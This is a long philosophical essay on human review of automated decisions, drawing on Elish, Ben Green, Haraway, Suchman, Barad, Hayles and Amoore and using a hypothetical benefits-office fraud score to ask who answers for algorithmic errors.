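Vasquez is a difficult case for Elish's argument. Operators sometimes do their jobs badly, and a critic could say that calling them moral crumple zones excuses carelessness and gives the next driver less reason to watch the road.

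Elish objects to operators taking the blame for things that other people controlled. She does not say that operators are blameless, and she considers it reasonable to hold people, rather than machines, accountable.

Her examples also differ in how much the operators could have done. Sterz and colleagues make moral responsibility depend on power, knowledge and self-control. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked knowledge, because their instruments misled them. The Air France pilots had the power to save the aircraft, but confusing warnings and probable panic made that power hard to use. Vasquez comes much closer to meeting all three conditions, so someone can excuse the first two crews without excusing her. She had completed the test route 73 times, her training had covered the ban on phones, and she would probably have had time to act if she had been watching.

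Still, Uber should have expected its drivers to stop paying attention. The NTSB says people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as the automation gets more reliable. It calls Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The consultant Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the investigators could describe loss of vigilance as inevitable and then name the driver as the probable cause. He goes too far if he means that she could not have put the phone away, because a typical lapse can still be avoidable. But the more typical a lapse is, the more an employer is to blame for failing to plan for it, and we can blame Uber for that without blaming Vasquez any less.

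Punishing operators also probably does little to make them careful. Uber could already dismiss drivers for using a phone, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 doing so. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the in-car cameras, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's before the crash.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds. It also changed its software, which in Uber's own simulation of the crash started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber could have made most of these changes earlier, while its safety drivers had no power to make any of them. The worry about weakening care therefore applies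 at least as much to companies, because managers who expect the operator to take the blame have less reason to fix the system.

### Rules that make the reviewer answer for the system

A law that requires human oversight can make reviewers answerable for decisions they don't control, even before anything has gone wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful" without defining the term precisely.

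Green argues that people cannot reliably do the job these policies give them, a claim that depends on experiments and field studies of reviewers. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed systems seem safe enough to use and shift the blame for errors from the leaders who chose a system to the front-line staff who operate it.

An American court case shows how oversight can make a system seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because if a score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court needed to decide whether the score was good enough to use.

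Green's example of shifting blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers investigated badly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

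He also describes how organisations can take credit for a system without answering for it. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support to offer job seekers. The service praises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics object, it says the algorithm is only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

### Justifying the system first

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify a system for high-stakes decisions before using it. He does not want governments simply to remove the reviewer or give up algorithms altogether.

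The agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police, because he thinks they would be unjust even if they were accurate and well supervised. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement. A reliable algorithm could make most of the decisions in a task that needs little judgement, while an unreliable one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

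If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it would also need evidence that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use the system, and monitoring once the system is in use. The agency would publish its justification and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved it. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

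In the benefits office, the agency could give caseworkers test files, some with known mistakes, such as loan repayments the model had classified as wages. The caseworkers would use their normal screens and have six minutes for each file. If they missed most of the mistakes, the agency could no longer present their approval as a safeguard, and it would be much harder to blame a caseworker for missing the same kind of mistake later.

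The NTSB made a similar recommendation after the Tempe crash. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars on public roads. Each application would include a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and experts would evaluate it. Arizona had no such approval process at the time.

Institutional oversight could become a formality too. A council that lacks time or expertise might approve an agency's report as quickly as a caseworker approves a flag, and Green acknowledges that the problem of properly involving the public is still unsolved. Approving a system in advance also does not correct its mistakes in individual cases. Even if the agency had justified its fraud score with good evidence, the family would still need someone with the time and authority to read the letter about the loan and restore their payments.

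## Haraway's challenge to the separate, all-seeing decision-maker

A caseworker with enough time and authority may still be a poor check on the fraud score if the score has already shaped how they see the case. Offices that rely on human review assume that the reviewer is separate from the machine and can judge the whole case from outside. Donna Haraway, an American feminist scholar who trained as a biologist, criticised both assumptions in the 1980s. She was writing about science, war and feminist politics, and did not discuss human review of automated decisions. Other writers later applied her ideas to drones and autonomous weapons.

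In *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1991, first published in 1985), Haraway doubts that people are separate from their machines. She also doubts, in *Situated Knowledges* (1988), that anyone can see everything from outside.

### The cyborg and three broken boundaries

A cyborg is part organism and part machine. The word dates from the 1960s, when researchers connected with NASA wanted to modify living things to survive in space. Turnbull traces the idea to laboratory rodents that scientists fitted with implants and used as stand-ins for astronauts.

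Haraway borrowed the cyborg for feminism when the US military was spending heavily on "Star Wars", a missile defence programme. According to the Yale Review's *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, American feminists tended to see technology as a tool of male oppression, and many preferred to stress women's closeness to nature. Haraway thought this gave up the chance to change technology. She calls her essay an "ironic political myth", so the cyborg is partly an invention, but she also uses it to describe how people already live.

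Haraway claims that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century. One was the boundary between humans and animals. In her view, neither language, tool use, social behaviour nor mental life convincingly sets humans apart.

Computing and biology had both weakened the boundary between organisms and machines. Older machines did not move or design themselves, but computers made it harder to tell what develops by itself from what somebody designed. Biologists had begun to describe living things as systems that process coded information. Haraway asks why our bodies should end at the skin, and suggests that severely disabled people may have the most intense experience of joining with a device.

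She also thinks the boundary between the physical and the non-physical has become imprecise. Microelectronic machines are everywhere and hard to see, and the best of them are "nothing but signals". But people still have to make them, and she draws attention to the women who assemble chips in Asia. The fraud score similarly reaches the caseworker as a number on a screen, without any sign of the engineers who built the model or the old claims used to train it.

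These claims are easy to overstate. Two things can differ even if no sharp line divides them. For example, chimpanzees can use tools but cannot review a benefits claim. Haraway herself says there is no *fundamental* separation between organism and machine in our formal knowledge, such as biology. Her claim about daily life matters more for human review. She argues that people think and act through their tools, which change what they can do.

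### Command, control and who draws the line

C3I, military planners' abbreviation for "command, control, communication and intelligence", was an $84 billion item in the 1984 US defence budget. Haraway treats it as an example of a wider ambition to translate the world into code, so that nothing resists control. In such a system, any part can connect to any other if both use the right code, and a human being is one more component to fit into the design. The engineers of 1954 who wanted an operator no more complex than an amplifier had much the same idea.

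Haraway says that interruption is the biggest threat to this kind of power. This is a problem for human review because a good reviewer has to interrupt. A caseworker who stops to phone a family gets through fewer flags that day, and if the manager counts only completed flags, the call looks like wasted time.

Haraway does not respond by defending a pure human being with no ties to machines. She writes that a cyborg world could mean a "grid of control" over the whole planet, or one in which people are not afraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She recommends looking at it both ways, because each view reveals dangers and possibilities that the other hides. She admits that cyborgs are the offspring of militarism and "patriarchal capitalism", but adds that illegitimate offspring are often unfaithful to their origins.

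Haraway holds people responsible even when the line between person and machine is blurred. If nature does not fix that line, people must be drawing it, and they are responsible for where they put it. Her essay argues for pleasure in confusing boundaries and for "responsibility in their construction". She also rejects a "demonology of technology", which would blame the machines themselves.

The benefits office has drawn several such lines. It calls the score "the system" and the caseworker's click "the decision", although the payment stops only because of the score, the click and the manager's threshold together. Someone also decided which parts of the file the caseworker would see. Elish's moral crumple zone depends on a similar line, since people can blame an operator for a whole system only if they see the operator as outside it and in charge. In Haraway's view, whoever drew these lines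 should have to justify them. *Beyond the Command* (2021) draws the same lesson from her work, arguing that designers should look beyond the single device and its user to the network of relations around them.

### The god trick

In "Situated Knowledges", Haraway describes feminists, herself included, as caught between two approaches to science. One treats every scientific claim as a move in a struggle for power. The other is feminist empiricism, whose supporters insist that objectivity still means something and that feminists need a better account of the world. Haraway wants to keep part of each, by admitting that all knowledge has a history while still seeking "faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She rejects the textbook picture of a detached observer who simply reports the facts, and jokes that only nonscientists, "including a few very trusting philosophers", believe it.

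Haraway calls the detached view "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Modern instruments make the trick more convincing. She describes a *National Geographic* book that showed readers the outer planets as if they were seeing them directly, though someone had reassembled and coloured the pictures from digital signals. Eyes are selective too, which Haraway says she learned partly by walking her dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with little colour vision and a huge capacity for smell. A dog's eye, an insect's eye and a spy satellite each pick out some things and miss others.

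Haraway thinks relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, repeats the god trick, because a relativist claims to be everywhere equally and so speaks from no particular place. Her alternative is situated knowledge. People always know things from a particular body, place and position, and they can be objective only by being open about how partial their view is.

For Haraway, a partial view makes someone more answerable because other people can challenge it. If I tell you where I was standing and what instrument I used, you can work out what I probably missed, compare it with what you saw from elsewhere, and ask me why I looked in that way. If I claim to have seen everything, you have no starting point for a challenge. Haraway calls such claims irresponsible in the literal sense of "unable to be called into account". Situated knowledge, she says, allows us to "become answerable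 for what we learn how to see".

A fraud score of 87, shown without explanation, looks like a view from nowhere. The agency would be more honest if it added that the model was trained on past claims, treats regular transfers as a sign of wages and does not take account of letters. The family could then explain that theirs is exactly the kind of case the model gets wrong. The caseworker's view is also limited, because they have six minutes and a screen that leaves out the letter. If the agency tells the family that a trained member of staff "reviewed the case", it presents the caseworker's limited view as complete, as it did with the model's score.

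Admitting the limits of a view makes accountability possible but does not guarantee it. An agency could publish a frank list of its model's blind spots and still ignore every complaint. Haraway explains why such a list is worth having, but the agency would also need a procedure for acting on it.

Haraway also sees good reason to trust the perspectives of people with less power, because they have a better chance of noticing the god trick. She warns that these perspectives are not "innocent", and that it is dangerous to romanticise them or to claim to see through other people's eyes. Both points apply in a benefits office. The family knows what the transfers are for and the staff do not, but a different family might lie about a loan. The caseworker should therefore ask the family and then check the answer.

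She extends this into a general rule that researchers should treat whatever they study as an actor. She says that ignoring people's agency when studying them leads to "gross error". *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related argument that debates about human oversight of automated decisions concentrate too much on the person who uses the AI, and should also cover whether the person being judged has the opportunity to understand, question and reshape the decision. A family has no such opportunity when an office stops their income without contacting them first.

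### Response-ability

In later books, Haraway writes responsibility as "response-ability", the ability to respond. The spelling shifts attention from who was at fault to whether people can notice what they are doing to others and act differently. Much of this work is about animals. In *When Species Meet* (2008), she discusses a character in a novel who looks after laboratory guinea pigs while flies feed on them, and who puts his arm in the cage to share their pain. This keeps him aware of what the animals are going through, though she does not think it makes the experiment innocent.

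*Staying with the Trouble* (2016) discusses Hannah Arendt's description of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps. Arendt was struck by his thoughtlessness. In Haraway's reading, he cared about duty and function but could not imagine the world that his work affected. Ordinary offices can encourage a far milder form of inattention. A caseworker with 70 flags a day can do everything the manager asks without picturing a family that has no money for food.

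Response-ability depends on working conditions as well as character. Caseworkers would have more of it if they had time to phone families and if someone told them which of their past approvals had been wrong. The idea is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility for preventing harm. Response-ability is less useful for deciding who owes the family an explanation or compensation. Even if the engineers, the manager and the caseworker all became more responsive, the family would still need to know where to send its complaint.

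### From drones to an argument about reviewers

One of the closest applications of Haraway's work to automated systems is Chandler's *A Drone Manifesto*, which argues that drones are cyborgs that people persist in describing as machines. Her main historical example is the Firebee, a jet-powered target designed in 1948 for training anti-aircraft gunners. An operator steered it from the ground using a box with a control stick and switches. Yet the manufacturer advertised it in 1953 as a bee with an "electronic brain", and the technical term for such flights was "nolo", short for "no live operator".

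Chandler finds the same habit in a 2015 headline about a hacker "killed by drone". The headline leaves out the sensor operators, image analysts, lawyers and ground forces who are also involved in a modern drone strike. She thinks critics of drones often make a similar mistake when they contrast inhuman machines with human victims. She proposes the double negative "I am not not a drone" as a way for people to accept responsibility for a system they are part of.

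*A Posthuman-Xenofeminist Analysis of the Discourse on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Jones, 2018) also applies feminist theory to the debate over autonomous weapons. Jones objects that people treat these weapons as exceptional, when armed forces already delegate killing to a much broader range of technologies. She develops this objection in a later book, which the legal scholar Fleur Johns discusses in an essay for Völkerrechtsblog. According to Johns, the book argues that participants in the debate assume humans and machines are separable, so they overlook the life-and-death decisions the two already make together. With the Patriot air defence system, for example, people are nominally in control but have little control in practice. Johns is broadly persuaded, but worries that calls for new rules suggest law has been absent until now, when existing commercial and military law already helps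 the companies that make such weapons.

In *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber say that feminist science and technology studies has refuted the idea that human control can secure human autonomy, because people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other. Discussing a planned European combat air system, they conclude that effective human control and assigning responsibility look feasible only if armed forces give up some of the speed that automation offers.

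Together with Haraway's essays, this work suggests an argument against the independent reviewer:

1. A human in the loop is an independent check only if the reviewer can judge a case in ways that do not depend on the machine.
2. People's abilities, including their ability to judge, come from their couplings with machines.
3. So adding a person to the loop does not add an independent judge.

Drone pilots illustrate how couplings produce abilities. In *Killing in a Posthuman World*, Bourke describes the training of Matt Martin, an experienced pilot learning to fly a Predator drone from a ground control station. His instructor yelled at him to "feel" the aircraft, although he could not feel wind or turbulence. He counted as fully trained only after the instructor saw him lean forward while landing, as if to see over the nose. The gesture was useless there, but it showed that Martin had begun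 to treat the drone as an extension of his body.

Risk scores can change people's judgement as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. The participants anchored on the score, meaning that they started from it and adjusted too little, so they adopted the model's pattern as their own. A reviewer who does this approves the model's judgement but adds little independent judgement.

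### Independence comes in degrees

The argument moves too quickly from "machines" in general to the particular machine under review. A caseworker who relies on a phone, a spreadsheet and a bank's website is a cyborg in Haraway's sense, but none of these tools contains the fraud model. The caseworker can use them to find information that the model was not given.

The argument would also imply that second medical opinions are worthless, because a second doctor probably went to a similar medical school, reads the same journals and uses the same scanners as the first. Having a lot in common makes the second opinion less valuable, but it still has some value, especially when the second doctor orders a different test.

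Independence therefore comes in degrees, and even a moderate amount is useful. Statistically, two judges are independent if an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. Suppose caseworkers who judge claims for themselves would wrongly suspect one honest family in five, and the model has wrongly flagged 100 honest families.

| How the caseworkers decide | Wrong flags they approve | Families who keep their income |
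|---|---|---|
| Always judge for themselves | 20 | 80 |
| Follow the score half the time | 60 | 40 |
| Always follow the score | 100 | 0 |

These invented figures are based on the assumption that caseworkers find the families the model got wrong no harder to judge than anyone else, which could easily be false. If the vendor trained the model on the office's past decisions, and caseworkers had been treating regular transfers as wages for years, the model would have learned the mistake from them. Hiding the score from a caseworker would not help much, because the caseworker would tend to make the same mistake. Haraway's point is strongest here, because a person and a machine can share a history even if the person never sees the machine's output on a particular case.

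The best protection is separate evidence. Baum and Laux's test is whether the person could have reached the judgement by other means. A caseworker who reads the letter and phones the family passes it for this case, even if years of working with the model have affected their instincts. The letter can correct both those instincts and the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. That shows how much a machine can influence experts, but also that they had some ability of their own to begin with.

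An office could also change the order of the work. *Metis AI* (2026) contrasts having a person review an AI's recommendation with having the person do the task with the AI's support. It recommends the second for work that depends on judgement, relationships and interpreting norms. In the benefits office, the caseworker might look into the family's circumstances before seeing the score. That would take longer than six minutes, so the manager would have to accept fewer decisions a day. Hälterlein and Weber's conclusion about weapons involves the same trade-off between speed and control.

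Haraway could accept most of this reply. A caseworker who uses bank statements and phone calls still relies on machines, but gains a view from a different place, and Haraway thinks people see more by joining partial views. Her work supports a weaker conclusion than the argument above. Adding a person does not *by itself* add an independent judge, and an office that claims to have one should be able to explain what the reviewer can see that the machine cannot.

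Baum and Laux's definition of a human overseer fits this conclusion. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene and substantially reduce its risks. The definition is based on what the person can do and does not require anyone to be free of machines.

*Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (2025), which extends Haraway's cyborg to everyday AI use, rejects the idea that independence defines humanity and suggests that relying on AI need not mean a loss of authenticity. That may reassure someone who writes with an AI's help, but it is less reassuring for a caseworker whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A reviewer also gives the office a named person who answers for decisions. Doubts about independence weaken this reason for having a reviewer much less, since it mostly does not depend on the reviewer being independent.

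### Criticisms of the cyborg

Some critics think the cyborg is too close to the military to be much use in opposing it. Bourke argues that Western armed forces created the posthuman, her term for the merging of people and technology, and have been quick to exploit it. The Pentagon's research agency celebrates flexible and heterogeneous networks in language that a posthumanist might use. Bourke also points out that the laws of war assume a willing human agent who can be held accountable, so blurring the line between people and machines could weaken those laws. She is responding to the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, but the objection applies to Haraway too.

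Haraway's remark about unfaithful offspring expresses a hope that people will use military technology for other purposes but does not show that they will, so it is only a partial answer. But Bourke does not want to restore the old division between human and machine, and thinks it is too late to do so. She looks instead to Braidotti's feminist version of posthumanism for a way forward.

A post on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, criticises the cyborg's freedom from its origins. It links Haraway's figure to a message in liberal American feminism that Kamala Harris could emerge "unrepentantly" from a legacy of militaristic capitalism and still be the progressive choice. This seems unfair to Haraway's essay, which repeatedly mentions the cyborg's military origins, but it is a reasonable warning about how others might use the idea. An agency could avoid discussing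 who bought the model and why by saying that its decisions emerge from a complex network of people and machines.

The most serious criticisms are about race. Haraway suggests that "women of colour" might be understood as a cyborg identity, built from several outsider identities. Her examples include young Korean women recruited from high school for electronics assembly and the sex industry. Haraway draws on Chela Sandoval's work, but according to Turnbull, Sandoval saw problems of universalising and appropriation in the cyborg. Malini Johar Schueller argued in 2005 that white feminist theorists bring in race by analogy, which makes racial difference look like a version of something more familiar and hides what is particular about it. In 2021 Julie DeCook called the essay a *white* cyborg's manifesto and criticised the "overwhelmingly Western ideology" behind feminist theories of technology.

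Haraway's essays contain some replies to her critics. She credits Sandoval with the idea of "women of colour" as a coalition that people choose to build, with no natural essence in common. She asks who counts as "us" in her own writing, and says that she writes from a white, professional, middle-class position. She also reports that another scholar, Zoe Sofoulis, criticized her for overlooking the colonial side of a science fiction novel she admired. "Situated Knowledges" warns against appropriating the views of less powerful people, a warning one of her critics might have made.

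These passages show that Haraway saw the danger, but not that she avoided it. The argument about reviewers is less open to this criticism because it rests only on the claim that people's tools shape their judgement, and does not use anyone's oppression as a metaphor. It could still fail in a similar way if it went no further than the claim that "we" are all cyborgs. The fraud model involves both the caseworker and the family, but the caseworker uses it to sort claims, and the family's claim is among those sorted. A wrong score can harm the family without affecting the caseworker's pay.

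## Agency as a product of how people and machines are arranged

In the benefits office, neither the model nor the caseworker alone could have taken away the family's income. The office created that power by connecting the model, a threshold, a screen and the caseworker.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, calls such an arrangement of people and machines a configuration. She argues that the capacity to act belongs to the configuration, and that this should change how we think about responsibility.

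### Why rules need judgement

Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for UN talks on autonomous weapons, starts from the point that no rule fully specifies its own application, so someone has to judge whether it covers a given situation. For example, if an office tells caseworkers to stop paying people who have undeclared wages, a caseworker must decide whether a monthly transfer from a relative counts as wages. The office could add that loan repayments do not count, but someone would still have to decide whether an unwritten arrangement between relatives was a loan.

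Suchman describes rules as having a "strategic vagueness" that makes them useful in situations their writers never imagined, as long as the people applying them have the right skills.

Her main example is the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that soldiers may attack combatants but not civilians. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to tell them apart, and a 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Neither lists identifying features. Many fighters wear no uniform, and soldiers must also spare fighters who are wounded or surrendering. To apply the rule, soldiers therefore need to understand what is going on around them, which armed forces call situational awareness.

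Suchman also uses a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas made when he criticised the "Star Wars" missile defence programme in the 1980s. Testers can check whether software meets its specification, but it is much harder to find out whether the specification suits the conditions in which people will use the software. A vendor could show that its fraud model detects every regular transfer correctly, and the family would still lose its income, because regular transfers are not always wages. The office relies on the caseworker to notice the mismatch.

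Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, finds a similar confusion in claims about precise weapons. A missile can hit exactly where its crew aimed even if the crew aimed at the wrong people. In 2010, US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans in Uruzgan, and a more accurate missile would not have helped. Suchman cites Derek Gregory's study of the strike, which describes a scattered and noisy network of air and ground forces that tried to make a "positive identification" of a threat and got it wrong.

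### What a configuration makes possible

Suchman thinks people's judgement depends on their circumstances, which complicates the contrast between people who have judgement and machines that only follow rules. Her briefing describes autonomy as "a capacity enabled by particular configurations of people and technologies".

Suchman's *Agencies in Technology Design* describes a civil engineer who uses design software on a road project. She understands the drawing on the screen better because she has also visited the site, studied other documents and talked to the people involved.

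The caseworker's abilities likewise depend on how much of the file they can see and whether they have time to phone the family.

Suchman therefore asks what human responsibility a configuration allows. Her most practical answer is that judging whether a rule applies takes time, and automation tends to leave less of it. She accepts that people and machines can work as a team, but only if designers preserve enough time for deliberation, which limits how much they can automate. She also keeps the idea of meaningful human control, which she defines by whether someone can make a deliberate judgement about whether a target is lawful.

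An employer that took this seriously would need to know whether a competent person had approved each decision, and also whether any competent person in that position could have judged the case properly.

### The military decision loop

Military writers often describe combat as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is, chooses a response, carries it out and then looks again. Armed forces are interested in automation partly because they want to get through these steps faster than their opponents.

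Suchman (2023), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, criticises the assumption that there is a clear signal to observe. Those who rely on the loop treat ambiguity on the ground as noise that better data and processing should remove, but some situations are themselves ambiguous. For example, if a man carries a rifle in a region where many farmers own one, a better camera gives a sharper picture but may not reveal whether he is a fighter.

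A loop can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suchman cites a study by Lindsay, who served with a US special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province. Lindsay found that the unit's way of choosing targets strengthened its narrow view of the area and its preference for direct action. The process kept producing targets but reduced informed contact with residents. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the vendor retrained its model on caseworkers' approvals. Each hurried approval of a wrong flag would enter the data as confirmed fraud, and the model would become more likely to flag regular transfers.

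Suchman calls for a different kind of situational awareness, one that recognises the part ignorance plays in military action. A benefits office could apply this idea by having the caseworker's screen list the documents it doesn't show.

### What machines could do in 2016 and can do now

Suchman's 2016 briefing makes several claims about technology and a conceptual claim that applying a rule takes judgement in the situation. The conceptual claim could be true whether or not a machine is capable of such judgement.

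Her claims about technology were much more pessimistic. She wrote that sensors might identify something as human but could not tell civilians from fighters, and that a machine could direct itself only if its designers unambiguously specified the conditions for each action. She also wrote that AI had made no progress with situational awareness in unpredictable settings. She thought the problem was probably unsolvable.

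The claim about specification is less convincing today, because developers of large AI models do not write out the conditions for each response. A model can read a vaguely worded rule and a letter about a loan, and explain why the rule probably does not apply. Suchman anticipated an objection based on machine learning and replied that learning algorithms still needed data in specified formats. That reply is much weaker now that models accept ordinary text, speech and pictures. Given the letter, a current model might well do better than a caseworker who has not seen it.

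Armed forces have also adopted weapons with greater autonomy. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports that Ukraine has used loitering munitions (weapons that can wait over an area before attacking) without human approval in the final stage. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe American military AI as operating across "a spectrum of ever-increasing autonomy".

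Whether a weapon can reliably distinguish civilians from fighters depends on the weapon and the war, and its use does not show that it can. Suchman's practical worries still apply, since realistic tests are difficult and enemies work hard to defeat assumptions about how they will behave. But progress since 2016 makes it hard to maintain that no machine could reliably make the distinction. Suchman's conclusion that autonomous weapons are unlawful relied heavily on that claim, so it now needs evidence about current systems.

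Her argument about configurations does not depend on machines being bad at judgement. An excellent model would still make mistakes if the office withheld the letter from it.

### Treating people and things alike

Suchman's work has much in common with actor-network theory, an approach in science and technology studies. Its supporters recommend "generalized symmetry", which means describing the contributions of people and things in the same terms, without assuming from the start that only people act. They call any person or thing that takes part in a process an "actant". In the benefits office, the caseworker, the score, the threshold and the screen are all actants.

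This method can reveal dependencies that are easy to miss. In *Agencies in Technology Design*, Suchman discusses Dawn Goodwin's research on anaesthesia. During an operation, the work of keeping the patient alive passes from the patient's own body to a combination of staff, machines and routines, and then back again. No single part could do the work alone. Suchman also describes Margun Aanestad's study of keyhole surgery, in which surgeons see inside the patient through a camera and monitors. To operate, the surgeons depend on people, mostly women, who keep adjusting the equipment and whom few would think of as designers.

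Suchman values these studies but does not conclude that people and things contribute in the same way. One difference is what they can perceive. Hälterlein and Weber quote her remark that machines followed a user's actions "through a very small keyhole". Today's models can take in far more, but the fraud model still receives only the data that someone supplies, whereas a suspicious caseworker can call someone to find out more. Hälterlein and Weber therefore describe the relationship as reciprocal but asymmetrical.

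People, unlike fraud scores, also have something at stake. After a wrong decision, a caseworker can lose a job or a family can go hungry. Suchman also warns that talk of clever machines can hide the workers behind them. She cites Alexandra Chasin, who argues that the image of an obliging, labour-saving machine conceals bank staff, programmers and the people who make the chips. A list that treats all actants as equals could hide these inequalities too, unless it also showed who had power over whom.

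### Barad's cut

If people and machines depend on each other so closely, we need to explain how they come to look separate. Karen Barad, a feminist philosopher and physicist, developed an explanation from Niels Bohr's work on quantum physics. Barad's basic unit is the whole situation, including the instrument, whereas we usually imagine a scientist and an object that exist separately until an instrument connects them. The experimental arrangement makes what Barad calls a "cut", which divides this whole into something that observes and something observed. A different arrangement would divide it differently.

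Suchman applies the idea to people and machines, and argues that the human-machine interface is a series of cuts that people make in practice. Research by the computer scientist Susanne Bødker illustrates this. When work goes smoothly, people look *through* an interface at whatever they are working on, but when something goes wrong they look *at* the interface. A caseworker who trusts the score looks through it and sees a suspicious family. If forty families in a row score exactly 87, the caseworker looks at the score itself and wonders whether the software is broken.

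Written records also make a cut between who decides and what informs the decision. Suppose the office's log reads "Model score: 87. Decision: approved by caseworker." In this entry, the model is a source of information and the caseworker is the person who decided. The office could instead record that the score exceeded the manager's threshold of 80, that the screen left out a letter, and that the caseworker had six minutes to decide. Both entries would be accurate, but only the longer one draws attention to the manager and the screen's designers.

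Barad thinks the material world limits where people can put the cut, because it "kicks back". The caseworker did not read the letter, and no description can change that. But people do have some choice, and their choice has consequences, so Barad concludes that "accountability is mandatory". Suchman adds that this kind of accountability means examining what an arrangement does, for better and worse, and staying involved in changing it, rather than finding a single author. Weber and Suchman (2016) take the same approach to weapons in *Human–machine autonomies*. They treat military automation as the result of practices in which people can intervene, and reject the idea that it is an inevitable advance.

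"Decision-maker" and "tool" are roles, and an organisation's practices help to determine who or what fills them. This claim is enough for thinking about human review, without Barad's larger claim that relations exist before the things they relate. The larger claim is hard to accept in the benefits office, since the caseworker existed before taking the job and the vendor could sell the same model elsewhere.

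### Hayles and the enhanced individual

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles examines the idea that no absolute line separates organisms from machines, or bodily life from computer simulation. She does not reject every version of it, but in a passage Amoore quotes in *On Intuition*, she warns against grafting the posthuman onto the liberal humanist subject. People who do this accept that there is no absolute line but keep the old picture of a separate, rational person who owns their choices.

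Hayles gives the example of Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics. According to *Pernicious Couplings and Living in the Splice*, an essay on her work, Wiener redescribed the human body as a pattern of information but still wanted to preserve the individual's control. Hayles also discusses the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined downloading a person's consciousness into a computer. The person would lose their body yet somehow remain the same self.

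Plans for military "human-machine teams" often contain a similar graft. In Hayles's terms, they extend the commander's senses and speed up the commander's reactions but assume that the person who decides stays the same. Bode finds that American and British documents tend to put the human at the top and treat machines as tools that make up for human weaknesses. This reasoning resembles an old engineering practice of listing what people and machines each do better, then dividing the work accordingly. Critics of such lists reply that giving a task to a machine changes the job that remains. Someone who used to search for targets and now monitors a system that searches for them has to stay alert with little to do, which people find difficult.

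### The surgeon and the robot

In *Cloud Ethics* (2020), the political geographer Louise Amoore develops Hayles's warning into a criticism of the human in the loop. The book covers policing, borders and weapons, but one of its clearest cases comes from Amoore's interviews with surgeons who were learning to operate on cancer patients with robots.

In UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Cloud Ethics*, a recorded conversation about the book, Amoore recalls that surgeons kept saying "we". She asked whether they meant the surgical team and learned that they meant the robot as well. Its rotating wrist let them reach places in a patient's body they could not reach before and changed how they experienced their own bodies.

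This "we" also includes other people. Dwyer and O'Grady's *Cloud Ethics*, a collection of reviews with a reply from Amoore, explains that the robot's software contains traces of many past movements by people and machines. A surgeon's hand movement may therefore depend on earlier operations by surgeons the patient will never meet.

When surgery goes wrong, lawyers look for a surgeon who made a mistake, and after a wrongful drone strike, they look for a pilot or an analyst. In *On Intuition*, Amoore describes this as a search for the "human in the loop", and argues that it doesn't account for how machine learning has changed that person. She thinks the errors of a neural network call for a wider, more distributed ethics.

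Two surgeons who operate together can each answer for what they did. A surgeon who uses a robot can also explain why it was suitable for the patient and what they did when it gave a warning. Working together therefore does not rule out accountability, although Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, takes Amoore to mean that it does for both the surgeon and the robot. The surgeon's answers may still leave much of an error unexplained, which is a better reason for looking beyond the surgeon.

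Amoore's argument about hidden decision-makers is more convincing. She describes a police force that uses an algorithm to help decide whether to keep someone in custody. The officer on duty makes the decision, but the risk score reflects many thousands of earlier decisions and their outcomes. With facial recognition, someone has to choose how close a match must be before the police take an interest in a person. Such systems contain people "all the way down", in Amoore's phrase. She wants us to look for human responsibility in more places, and thinks the phrase "human in the loop" draws attention to only one. She also asks *which* people the phrase refers to.

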